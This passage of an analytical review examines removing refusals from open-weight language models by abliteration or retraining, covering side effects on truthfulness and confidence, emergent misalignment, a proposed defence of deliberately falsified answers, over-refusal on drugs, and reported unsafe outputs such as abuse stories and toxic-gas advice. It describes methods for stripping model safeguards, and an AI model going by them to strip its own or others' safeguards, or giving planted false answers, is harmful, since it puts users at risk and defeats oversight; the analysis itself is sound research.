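This poor result comes from one retraining recipe, so it doesn't show that retraining always goes this badly. Most of the training material was passages from books, with harmful examples mixed in. Retraining a model mostly to continue book passages could easily make it worse at summarising a meeting, whether or not it also lost its refusals. By contrast, Perplexity reported no loss of reasoning ability after it retrained DeepSeek-R1.

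Weight editing seems to do almost no harm to summaries, where the model is given all the facts, but a question about a sedative requires the model to recall them. TruthfulQA is closer to that kind of question, and weight editing lowered all six models' scores on it by 1 to 6 percentage points. Arditi and colleagues had also found small but consistent losses on TruthfulQA. Halloran's edits didn't always remove the refusals, either. One model still refused 71% of StrongREJECT's prompts, down from 81%, and lost about 5% of its usefulness.

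Neither of Halloran's tests measures correctness on drugs, sexual content or violence. If the losses on drug questions were similar to those on TruthfulQA, careful weight editing would add a few errors per hundred answers, a small number compared with the errors models already make. In HRIPBench, two unaltered models differed by 29 points in accuracy on drug safety. For a person asking about a sedative, the choice of model could therefore matter more than the edit, though a badly chosen edit could matter more than the choice of model.

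### False answers by design

Some false answers may be deliberate in future. Young describes a defence that Mark Russinovich proposed in *Fool's Gold* (2026). It makes a model give falsified answers to most hazardous requests once its refusals are gone, rather than trying to stop people from removing them.

A convincing but useless answer may be the best available outcome when the request is about making a weapon, and it might well score highly on StrongREJECT. The same kind of answer to the question about a sedative could kill the person who asked. A developer who used this defence would need a model that separates the two kinds of request very reliably, and the evidence on refusals gives little reason to think models can.

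If developers adopted the defence for drugs and weapons but not for history, removing refusals would, by design, be less clean on the hazardous subjects. The defence would also be hard to detect from outside, since a planted falsehood looks the same as an ordinary mistake unless someone checks the answer.

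## Changes in behaviour outside the forbidden topics

The fourth test of clean removal is whether the model behaves as it did before on tasks that never involved a refusal. Changes on these tasks are called off-target effects. They can affect someone who never asks about drugs, sex or gore, but uses an uncensored model to summarise contracts or fix code and assumes that only the refusals are gone.

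Removing refusals usually leaves general knowledge intact. Truthfulness and expressions of doubt seem more likely to change. Nearly all the evidence comes from removing refusals on many harmful subjects at once, so it can't show directly whether removing them on drugs affects other behaviour more than removing them on politics.

### What else an edit can remove

Researchers usually compute a refusal direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. The two sets may also differ in style, subject and the reasoning they call for, and the direction picks up these differences too. Cristofano (2026), in *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, writes it as

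r = s + α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + …

Here r is the computed direction and s is the part that concerns refusal. Each a is a direction for something else, such as logic, coding or a style of writing, and each α is the amount of it in r. An edit that removes r also removes some of each a. Cristofano found modest overlaps in a small Qwen model, where r had a cosine similarity of about −0.22 with a direction for logic and 0.18 with one for coding.

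An edit may accidentally remove a model's caution more easily than its logic. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), which is not about refusals, reports suppressing 20 features tied to expressing possibility. The model then made flat statements with "is" or "did" in all 206 cases where it had correctly hedged before. Suppressing 20 random features or 20 features tied to expressing necessity had no such effect, so a small edit may remove doubt much more easily than certainty.

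### Bets on Warsaw shares

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) is the most direct test of off-target effects. Fafuła ran a simulated investment fund in which models debate shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, and compared Google's Gemma-4-26B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B with an abliterated version of each, both from the same publisher.

Each of the four models played a research director who had to bet on whether a share would go up or down. All four received the same analysts' briefs and debate transcript. With each bet, they gave a time horizon, their confidence from 0 to 1, the main risks, and a one-sentence "confession" arguing against their own decision. With 60 shares, 18 weeks and five repetitions, each model made 5,400 decisions, or 21,600 in all.

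The original models never refused this task, so the edit had no refusals to remove. Weekly share price movements are also close to random, so a steady difference between two versions of a model reflects inclination rather than skill. The table shows what changed after abliteration.

| | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Bets that a share would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | −0.008 | +0.109 |
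| Length of confession | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of confession | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |
| Words such as "although" per 100 words of confession | 0.79 → 2.18 | 1.29 → 2.28 |
| Decisions with a one-week horizon | −0.2 points | −42.0 points |

The increase in optimism is the firmest result. Fafuła predicted it before collecting the data, and the 95% confidence intervals are 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen. The main Warsaw index rose 15.4% over the period, but both versions of each model were tested on the same market. In weeks when the market fell, the gap between versions was still 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen.

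The extra optimism did not reflect skill. On the 20 largest companies, the abliterated Gemma gained 0.57% in an average rising week and lost 0.61% in an average falling one, while the original stayed near zero in both. General damage doesn't explain the change well either, since all four models kept to the required format and Qwen's scores for following instructions were identical before and after abliteration. Gemma did become somewhat vaguer, naming a concrete price or level that would change its decision in 85% of cases instead of 95%.

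Fafuła's central claim is that the same edit raised stated confidence in Qwen and lowered it in Gemma. I think this is overstated, because although confidence did rise in Qwen, Gemma's average fell by less than a hundredth of the scale. The share of Gemma's decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%, but Fafuła chose that cutoff after seeing the data. At 0.45, the cutoff chosen in advance, there was almost no difference in either model.

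Fafuła uses the reversal to reject the simpler explanation that uncensored models just speak more freely, which would raise confidence everywhere. But a drop of 0.008 in one model is weak evidence against that explanation.

The finding that the models lost uncertainty words is also less secure than the finding of optimism, because Fafuła finalised the word list only after the run. The loss seems to have affected the models' wording more than their choices. In all four models, the five repeated bets on the same share agreed 91% to 95% of the time.

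Fafuła acknowledges that the study covers one publisher's edits, one task in Polish, one assigned role and one 18-week period. The optimism might also be a general tendency to be positive or agreeable. Fafuła also didn't test a random edit of similar size, so the shift could come from disturbing the weights rather than from removing refusals in particular.

Some changes in a downloaded model have nothing to do with the edit. An earlier pilot by Fafuła compared versions compressed by different methods, and one of its main findings did not hold up with uncompressed models. Later, an outdated template that came with the abliterated Gemma garbled the model's instructions, so Fafuła had to discard that run and repeat it.

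### Random edits as a comparison

*Ablating Safety* (Isaac and Gervais, 2026), the experiment on computer-security tasks that Young cites, did test random edits. The goal was for three small Qwen models (0.5 to 3 billion weights) to help with authorised security work while still refusing misuse. Isaac and Gervais suppressed directions in the models' activations, and separately tried further training. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the last column gives the share of misuse requests that the models answered.

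| | Security tasks | General tasks | Misuse requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Random direction suppressed | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Refusal direction suppressed | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Four refusal directions suppressed | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Trained on security tasks | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Trained on harmless examples only | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.30 |

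Suppressing the refusal direction barely changed the general score but made the models answer far more misuse requests. The random edit did not have this effect on misuse requests, so the effect was specific to the refusal direction. On the security requests, however, both edits lowered refusals from 17% to 11%. Without the random edit for comparison, the researchers could have attributed that whole drop to the refusal direction.

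The last row shows an off-target effect in the reverse direction. Further training on only harmless examples tripled the share of misuse requests that the models answered, so people can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to.

The experiment used only ten misuse requests and 20 general tasks per model, too few to rule out a loss of several points in general ability. The security scores are also fragile. In a pilot with fewer prompts, suppressing the refusal direction lowered the same three models' security scores by 0.08 to 0.12.

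### Mathematics and coding

Standard benchmarks have many more questions, so they can detect smaller losses. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) checked which editing programs would run on 16 models, but gives scores before and after editing for only three. Young edited each of the three with three methods and tested the edited versions on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage solved.

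| | Before | Worst edit | Best edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 44.6 | 40.1 | 44.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.5 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 70.9 | 52.1 | 72.4 |

The changes range from a gain of 1.51 points to a loss of 18.81, both on Yi. Each score has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. The gain is within that margin and the loss is far outside it, although the loss comes from a single run.

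Young suggests that mathematical reasoning may rely on some of the same mechanisms as refusal. That can't fully explain Yi's result, because the other two edits barely affected its mathematical performance. However, the main results don't include how many refusals those two edits removed, and they may have done little damage because they removed few.

Young's 2026 study of 42 edited models gives a better idea of the usual effect on ability. Average scores across five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and coding changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. Of the 42 models, 41 also refused fewer harmless requests.

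The worst damage came from an adjustment intended to make one kind of edit more thorough. It lowered Gemma-4-31B's refusals by a further 20 points, but it also lowered the model's score on a coding test by 53 points. Thorough removal doesn't always do this much damage. Four abliterated models released by other people refused less than the best of Young's edits of the same models, and their average scores changed by no more than a point.

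### Whether careful editing avoids the cost

Removing refusals may reduce truthfulness even when it barely affects general knowledge. An informal test posted online compared Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B with an abliterated version that had about 216,000 downloads. The MMLU score fell only from 84.4% to 83.8%, but the TruthfulQA score fell from 40.3% to 34.5% under one scoring method and from 58.3% to 51.4% under another.

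The publisher of the abliterated model describes its method as crude, so careless editing could have caused the loss. But Arditi et al. and Halloran also found consistent, mostly smaller losses on TruthfulQA with other edits. The informal test didn't include a more careful edit of the same model, which would have helped to show whether carelessness was the cause. The edit may also have made the model more agreeable and so more willing to accept popular beliefs, which would fit Fafuła's results on optimism.

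Cristofano makes the strongest case that careless editing is the problem. The proposed remedy is to compute directions for abilities and styles worth protecting, estimate how much of each is mixed into the refusal direction, and subtract those parts before editing. To measure unwanted change, Cristofano compared the models' predictions on ordinary text before and after:

KL = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

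Here p(w) is the edited model's probability that token w comes next, and q(w) is the original model's. The sum covers every possible next token, and the result is 0 if the edit changed nothing. On one Qwen model with four billion weights, a standard edit gave 2.088 and the cleaned edit gave 0.044. Both edits ended all refusals in the test.

This measure is a poor guide to lost ability. Across 56 modified models, Young found almost no correlation between a similar measure, taken only at the first token of the reply, and changes in benchmark scores (−0.03). A measure covering whole answers correlated more strongly (−0.48). Cristofano also measured how well the models predicted full passages of encyclopedia text. The standard edit made these predictions clearly worse in four of the five models, and the cleaned edit barely affected them. For mathematics and coding, Cristofano gives results only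 for the cleaned edit, and these again measure how well the models predicted text rather than whether they solved problems.

The cleaning itself may not have made the difference. At the layer Cristofano examined in one model, all the concept directions together accounted for only about 3.5% of the refusal direction, so subtracting them would leave it pointing nearly the same way. The method also repeats the edit several times and adjusts its strength, and these steps may matter more.

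Cristofano lists uncertainty about facts among the things to remove along with refusal. An edit could therefore leave mathematics and coding intact, and count as clean by Cristofano's standard, yet make a model express less doubt. Large losses in mathematics and coding look mostly avoidable, but there is less reason to think that losses in caution or truthfulness are.

### Emergent misalignment

Retraining carries a different risk, known as emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The resulting models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

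*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports similar results from training GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct advice about the same subjects had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

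The researchers traced much of the effect to a feature in the model's activations that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced their bad behaviour.

Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse and had rewarded for answering every request. It received a misalignment score of 7% on 44 questions chosen to reveal misalignment. Its bad answers, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, were confined to a few areas. When the researchers trained it on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o did after the same training. So the lack of refusals did not by itself cause emergent misalignment or protect against it.

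Nobody had removed refusals from this version, so it isn't quite an uncensored model in the usual sense. Nobody seems to have published results for the same questions on an abliterated model. Abliteration doesn't train the model further on bad examples, so it shouldn't cause emergent misalignment in the same way.

When someone retrains a model to answer drug questions, false answers in the training data are probably a bigger danger than the subject itself. Training on correct advice about doses should be fairly unlikely to affect behaviour on other subjects. But if an unreliable model wrote the answers and many were wrong, the retrained model could behave badly on other subjects as well as make mistakes about drugs. The same may be true of politics, since training on wrong answers caused similar amounts of misalignment in every subject that Wang and colleagues tried, including mathematics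 and science.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that the effect also depends on the subject of the training, the model and the format of the replies. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to reverse it in a model trained on insecure code. That repair may be incomplete, because *Conditional misalignment* reports that such repairs can leave bad behaviour that appears only in certain contexts. The repaired models behaved well on TruthfulQA and simple questions, so an ordinary check could miss the problem.

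### Whether a narrower removal costs less

If political refusals are a narrow addition to a model, removing only those might change less of its other behaviour. The closest test compares two other subjects, cybersecurity and a broad category called safety. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) trained models to make their own refusals less likely on one subject or the other, without showing them any harmful answers. The table shows refusal rates for a Mistral model with seven billion weights.

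| Subject of the requests | Original | Cybersecurity refusals removed | Safety refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 6% | 10% |
| Safety | 94% | 64% | 37% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 94.5% | 39.5% |
| Medical and legal | 46% | 40% | 17% |
| Privacy | 28% | 28% | 9.5% |

Removing the narrower set of refusals did much less harm to the others, which fits the argument for politics. A Qwen model showed the same pattern, although the researchers had to retrain all its weights for the safety removal and only a small set of added weights for the cybersecurity removal. When Mushtaq and colleagues added examples of the refusals they wanted to keep, Mistral's refusals on cybersecurity recovered fully after the safety removal, but its refusals on bias reached only 56.5%.

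The narrower removal preserved little more general knowledge than the broader one. MMLU scores fell by less than two points in both models, whichever refusals the researchers removed, partly because they stopped training while the drop on a sample of MMLU subjects was still under 3%.

Results from actual political removals don't clearly show smaller side effects either. In *Refusal Steering*, the average change over six general tests ranged from a loss of about 2.5 points to a gain of about 0.6, depending on the model. Young used different models and tests and found a fairly similar range, −4.2 to +0.9, for removals covering many harmful subjects. Neither study measured optimism or expressions of doubt, which a political removal might still change less.

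## Unsafe outputs reported on drugs, sexual content and violence

If removing refusals makes a model less cautious, this matters most where a confident mistake can injure someone. Drug questions are the clearest case. With sexual material and violence, the greater danger is usually that the model does what the user asked.

Most of the documented harm involves ordinary chatbots whose safeguards failed, not uncensored models. This may only be because evidence about uncensored models is hard to get. They run on people's own computers, where the developers can't see what anyone asks, according to the NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News, 2026).

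### Drugs

Someone who asks how much of a drug is dangerous and gets a refusal still knows that they don't have the answer, and may look elsewhere, take less, or guess. If they get a confident but wrong figure instead, they have no reason to keep looking. A figure that is too high can kill them, while one that is too low usually does little harm.

Answering is safer than refusing only if

p·c + (1 − p)·w < r

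Here p is the chance that the answer is right, c is the risk of serious harm after a right answer, w is the risk after a wrong one, and r is the risk after a refusal. With invented values of 0.5% for c, 10% for w and 2% for r, the model has to be right at least 84% of the time for answering to be no riskier than refusing. But if people who meet a refusal rely on a dealer's guess instead, r might be 5%, and being right 53% of the time would be enough. Much of the disagreement about refusals on drugs is about the values of p and r, and nobody seems to have measured r.

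HRIPBench gives some idea of p for ordinary models. On its 372 questions about amounts and timings, the accuracy of the models that Wang and colleagues tested often fell below 60%, even when they allowed a margin of error. In one of their examples, OpenAI's o3-mini suggested a ketamine dose a third above the reference figure. (The example is weaker than it looks, because the reference gives that figure as a minimum.)

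Another 150 questions are about mixing drugs. The models tended to overestimate the risks, but some of their answers seriously underestimated them. OpenAI's o4-mini rated opioids with ketamine as low risk "under careful medical supervision", which someone taking drugs at home doesn't have. The reference lists the mixture as dangerous because a person may pass out and choke on vomit.

The remaining 1,638 questions have yes-or-no answers, and on these the models made far more of one kind of mistake than the other. The table shows estimates calculated from the published accuracy rates, before and after the researchers gave the models passages from harm-reduction sources. The calculation treats "yes" as meaning "safe", which fits the paper's account but may not hold for every question.

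| | Safe, but the model said unsafe | Unsafe, but the model said safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 174 → 92 | 23 → 23 |
| o3-mini | 165 → 50 | 37 → 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 177 → 55 | 20 → 22 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 216 → 95 | 8 → 15 |
| OpenBio-70B | 668 → 734 | 2 → 0 |

OpenBio-70B had by far the lowest accuracy, at 59%, but it made almost no dangerous mistakes because it answered "no" to nearly everything. Its low score is a sign that it was useless more than dangerous, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of danger.

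None of these models was uncensored, and nobody seems to have run HRIPBench on an uncensored model. The right-hand column would be the most important result to check, because Fafuła's abliterated models became more optimistic about shares. If abliteration had the same effect on answers about drugs, the models might wrongly answer "safe" more often. Total accuracy could still rise, because they would also give fewer needless warnings.

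The best-documented death followed advice from an ordinary chatbot. In November 2023 Sam Nelson, an 18-year-old in California, asked ChatGPT how much kratom (a plant-based drug) would get him high, saying he didn't want to overdose. According to Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?*, it refused and suggested a health professional. Over the next 18 months its refusals softened, and it began to suggest doses and encourage him, once advising him to double his cough syrup dose. In May 2025 he died of an overdose of alcohol, Xanax and kratom, a combination he had discussed with ChatGPT hours earlier.

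Filter doesn't report what ChatGPT told Nelson about that combination, so the case doesn't establish that its advice caused his death. The case also fits neither side of the argument about refusals well. ChatGPT refused when he was trying to avoid an overdose, and the refusal didn't stop him from using drugs or asking again. Its later answers encouraged his drug use.

A 2024 study co-written by Brenda Curtis of the US National Institutes of Health looked at models' answers to questions from online recovery forums. Clinicians often rated the answers as warm and of high quality, but some were dangerous, such as advice to detox at home when the person needed medical supervision. Curtis told Filter that such errors are worse when the answer sounds credible and compassionate, because people trust it more.

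Vague advice can be dangerous too. *Lived Experience Not Found* (2024) compares models' advice on bad reactions to psychiatric medicines with experts' advice. Its standard is that advice should leave little or no room for risky interpretation. One of its sample replies suggests adjusting the dose of a medicine but doesn't specify whether to raise or lower it, or by how much.

There seems to be no public report of an injury or death that followed an uncensored model's advice on drugs, but such cases could go unreported. Nelson's mother could share his chat logs with a journalist, whereas another family might never learn that someone had consulted a model running on a laptop.

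Correct answers do harm mainly when the question is about manufacture. Orr (2026), in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, claims that any teenager can now download an altered model and get detailed instructions for making fentanyl. The claim may be true, but Alice's test doesn't support it, because it didn't cover recreational drugs or check whether the answers would work.

### Sexual content

A wrong answer about contraception or infection can do the same kind of harm as a wrong answer about a drug. Badly written fiction mostly wastes the reader's time. The serious harm comes from material that a model should never write, and that material is more harmful when the model writes it competently.

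In tests by the Financial Times and Alice, an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote stories depicting child sexual abuse, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

Removing refusals doesn't preserve limits on age and consent, because an ordinary model enforces those limits by refusing. After abliteration, the model may still detect that a character is a child, but this no longer makes it refuse. Retraining can have the same result if the training data includes examples of compliance but no examples of requests the model should still refuse.

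In a long role-play, a story may begin with two characters presented as adults and only many messages later reveal that one is a minor, or have one of them say no. To keep the limit, the model would have to stop partway through a story it had already begun. Removing refusals so that fiction is never interrupted removes the specific ability to do this.

At least in 2024, unaltered models already had weaker limits on sexual material than on other topics. Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) tested three of them with prompts that tend to get past safeguards. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses.

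| | GPT-4 | Mixtral-8x22B | Qwen2-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal behaviour | 0.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Fraud | 3.4 | 8.5 | 2.4 |
| Privacy | 3.4 | 15.0 | 2.5 |
| Pornography | 23.6 | 33.8 | 22.9 |

The gap is large in all three models. But the figures don't separate erotica about adults from abuse material, and one developer may permit what another counts as harmful.

In a more recent study, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked ordinary models from leading companies to write persuasive messages on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models complied with almost none of the requests on extreme topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request in the evaluation, without a jailbreak, so ordinary models can also produce the kind of text that parents might expect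 only from uncensored ones.

### Violence

A disturbing description and help with an attack can both involve wounds and weapons, but accuracy affects their harm differently. Accurate anatomy in a horror story harms nobody, and a mistake only makes the scene a little less convincing. When a model helps a would-be attacker with chemistry, a correct answer is the worst outcome, but a wrong one may still lead the attacker to injure himself and his neighbours, or it may make the attack fail.

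The published tests are almost entirely about attacks. Several of the prompts Orr lists state a violent purpose outright, unlike a request for a battle scene. The Financial Times and Alice found that the altered Gemma 3 answered a question about releasing a toxic gas in a crowded room. The Financial Times also removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware, and the model then answered a question about the lethal dose of a poison. The Irish Times does not report whether either answer was correct. There seems to be no published test of how removing refusals affects gory fiction or histories of atrocities.

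*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) is better evidence that altered models could give correct answers. It tested Llama 3 models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology relevant to weapons. Scores rose with model size, from about 55% at one billion weights to about 85% at 405 billion. Removing safeguards did not significantly change the scores, but it raised compliance with dangerous requests from typically under 5% to as much as 95%.

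These are two separate measurements, so they don't show that the answers given to dangerous requests were correct. Picking the correct option from four is also much easier than writing a working protocol. Still, the results suggest that the danger grows with model size, since a small uncensored model may comply with any request but give an attacker less useful information than a large one would.

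A model can also be dangerous because it encourages a user, even without any technical knowledge. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a US counterterrorism research consortium, told NPR that some abliterated models respond with bubbly enthusiasm to the idea of building a bomb. He worries about the effect on someone with no other social connections. Tests that score only the information in a reply would not measure this encouragement.

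There is little evidence of real use. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research how much explosive it would take to destroy a building in the US. WXXI News attributes this account to the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, and there is no sign that anyone has confirmed the claim. WXXI News also reports that people have used popular chatbots, with safeguards in place, to plan mass violence.

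Ordinary chatbots fail less often. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that three large commercial models gave unsafe answers to between 2.5% and 5.5% of the requests in two standard test sets. Small open-weight models can be much less safe. The unaltered Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of harmful requests in their original wording and 91.5% in the most effective rewording. Removing refusals from a model like that gives a determined user little they couldn't already get.

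### How many uncensored models there are

Several studies have searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, for uncensored models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, covered models published up to the summer of 2025. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) covered January 2024 to March 2026. Their totals differ because they counted different things.

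| Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | Listings that match words such as "uncensored" or "roleplay", including repackaged copies |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | About 11,000 | Models that a classifier picked out of 17,104 search results |
| 10a Labs | 3,471 | Original uncensored models, which others had repackaged into 8,164 copies |
| WXXI News | Over 6,000 | Abliterated models listed in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024 |

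Sokhansanj's 8,608 listings had about 43 million recorded downloads, not much more than the 38 million for a single popular model, the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. Download counts overstate the number of users, since one person may download the same model many times.

10a Labs counted about 89 new original models a month before November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, when software that automates making them became popular.

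In the peer-reviewed version of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models, which complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, and five unaltered models, which complied with 19.2%. Partial compliance counted as compliance. GPT-5 labelled the answers and agreed with Sokhansanj's own labels on 99.3% of a sample of 300, though no second person checked the labels. People often cite a different compliance rate, 74.1%, together with the 8,608 models, as if all of them had been tested. 10a Labs attributes that rate to a preprint of the paper.

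Most of the 50 prompts concern fraud, discrimination, disinformation and breaches of European or Chinese rules, though one is about making methamphetamine. The 80% figure is therefore weak evidence about drugs or sexual content. The results also add to the evidence that broken text is rare, since only 2.6% of the altered models' replies were nonsense and 0.6% were errors. The unaltered models produced neither.

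The same altered models received both harmful requests and political ones, such as a request for a poem praising Tibetan independence. On average, they complied more often with the prompts about Chinese rules than with those about EU rules. This seems to support the idea that political refusals are easier to remove.

This is weak support, though, because the Chinese set also includes prompts about hacking and data theft, and unaltered models already answered some of the political prompts fairly often. Altered DeepSeek models also showed the opposite pattern, complying with 80% of the EU prompts and 74% of the Chinese ones.

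To see what people do with uncensored models, 10a Labs searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend one. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing software made up 16% each. Another 92 were for sexual role-play or stories, most of them small projects with few followers.

10a Labs classed 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious. An AI classifier made these judgements in one pass, and nobody checked them against human labels. The definition of "malicious" also covers content that exploits the absence of safeguards, which could include merely crude content. The other 75% were ambiguous because the same function could serve lawful or harmful purposes.

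Uncensored models are also only part of the AI that runs without supervision. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,000 publicly reachable computers running open models of all kinds, without the monitoring that commercial platforms provide.

### The case for fewer refusals, and the reply

People who want fewer refusals can cite good examples. Wang's doctoral thesis, *AI applications in supporting online vulnerable communities*, describes how stigma and criminalisation drive people who use drugs away from formal care and towards online communities, where a delay can be fatal. A model that lectures them instead of answering adds to the delay. Novelists want to write love scenes between adults, and historians need to describe massacres plainly. These requests are lawful in most places, and refusing them protects nobody.

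Security work needs some of the same freedom. GitHub bans material that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows code that people could use to develop malware, because it considers such code educational and useful to defenders. Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, accepts that models without safeguards can help catch criminals and support security research. Hunter suggests police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks.

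Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular program for removing refusals, told NPR that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, and that this stifles intellectual life. He argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever. He sees a model as a tool for retrieving information, much like a search engine.

The critics' main reply is that nobody can release an uncensored model only to nurses and novelists. The *International AI Safety Report*, quoted by WXXI News, says it is difficult to tell legitimate uses from malicious ones once the weights are public. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago adds that removing refusals once took an informed and persistent person but is now much easier for an average one.

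Critics who work with drug users have a different objection. Lana Durjava of the International Network of People Who Use Drugs, who does not defend prohibition, told Filter that a model may draw conclusions too general for someone's particular situation. Mistakes about drugs can be fatal. Removing refusals does not provide the safeguards she wants, which are human vetting of the answers and a role for people who use drugs in designing the systems.

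Weidmann's comparison also leaves out that a chatbot, unlike a search engine, can talk to a teenager for 18 months, copy his tone and call his plan a great idea. Weidmann's argument about power is harder to answer, because it would still apply if every reply were accurate. But it supports letting people set their own rules more than it supports models with no rules.

Overall, there is a strong case for answering more questions but a much weaker one for removing all refusals. A harm-reduction worker needs accurate answers about overdoses, and a novelist needs explicit scenes between adults, but neither needs a model that will write abuse material or help release a toxic gas.

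### Narrower remedies

A developer that runs its own service can set different rules for different users. OpenAI's rulebook already permits erotica and gore in some contexts. A company could extend this to verified adults, or answer dosing questions from health service staff, and still refuse abuse material to everyone.

Such rules require the company to know who is asking, but Curtis lists anonymity among the advantages of AI for people who use drugs, because drug use carries so much stigma. Someone afraid of the police may prefer an uncensored model on a laptop to an accurate one that asks for identification.

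Drugbot, a chatbot from the British charity Cranstoun and the company Substancy, avoids this by limiting what it discusses rather than who can use it. It is anonymous, but it does not discuss buying or making drugs and gives no independent advice on medical detox or medication. If a message suggests an overdose risk, a wound or a first injection, it directs the person to human help. The developers first gave access only to professionals, then opened an early public version in December 2023. The design is promising, but Filter reports no test of the chatbot's accuracy.

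Supplying a general model with trusted sources is a cheaper option. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the sources nearly halved GPT-4.1's needless warnings on the yes-or-no questions, but the estimated number of dangerous mistakes stayed at 23. On mixing drugs, the worst underestimates of risk disappeared while smaller ones became more common. Good sources made the models more useful without clearly making them safer. Curtis recommends further safeguards, including clinical testing before release, continuing audits and a clear procedure for handing emergencies over to people.

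For security work, further training may be better than removing refusals. In Isaac and Gervais's experiment, training small models on security tasks improved their security work far more than suppressing the refusal direction did, and the trained models still refused most misuse.

Sokhansanj proposes aligning models with the values of particular communities or individuals, so that fewer people feel they need a fully uncensored model. This could work well for fiction and politics, where reasonable people want different things. It would also need fixed limits, since someone who wants abuse material shouldn't get to decide whether a model produces it.

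None of these measures controls copies that people have already downloaded. 10a Labs found that three accounts had published 52% of the repackaged models, so a hosting site could restrict a large share of new copies by acting against a few accounts. But when one of the three disappeared from Hugging Face, copies of its models remained available elsewhere.
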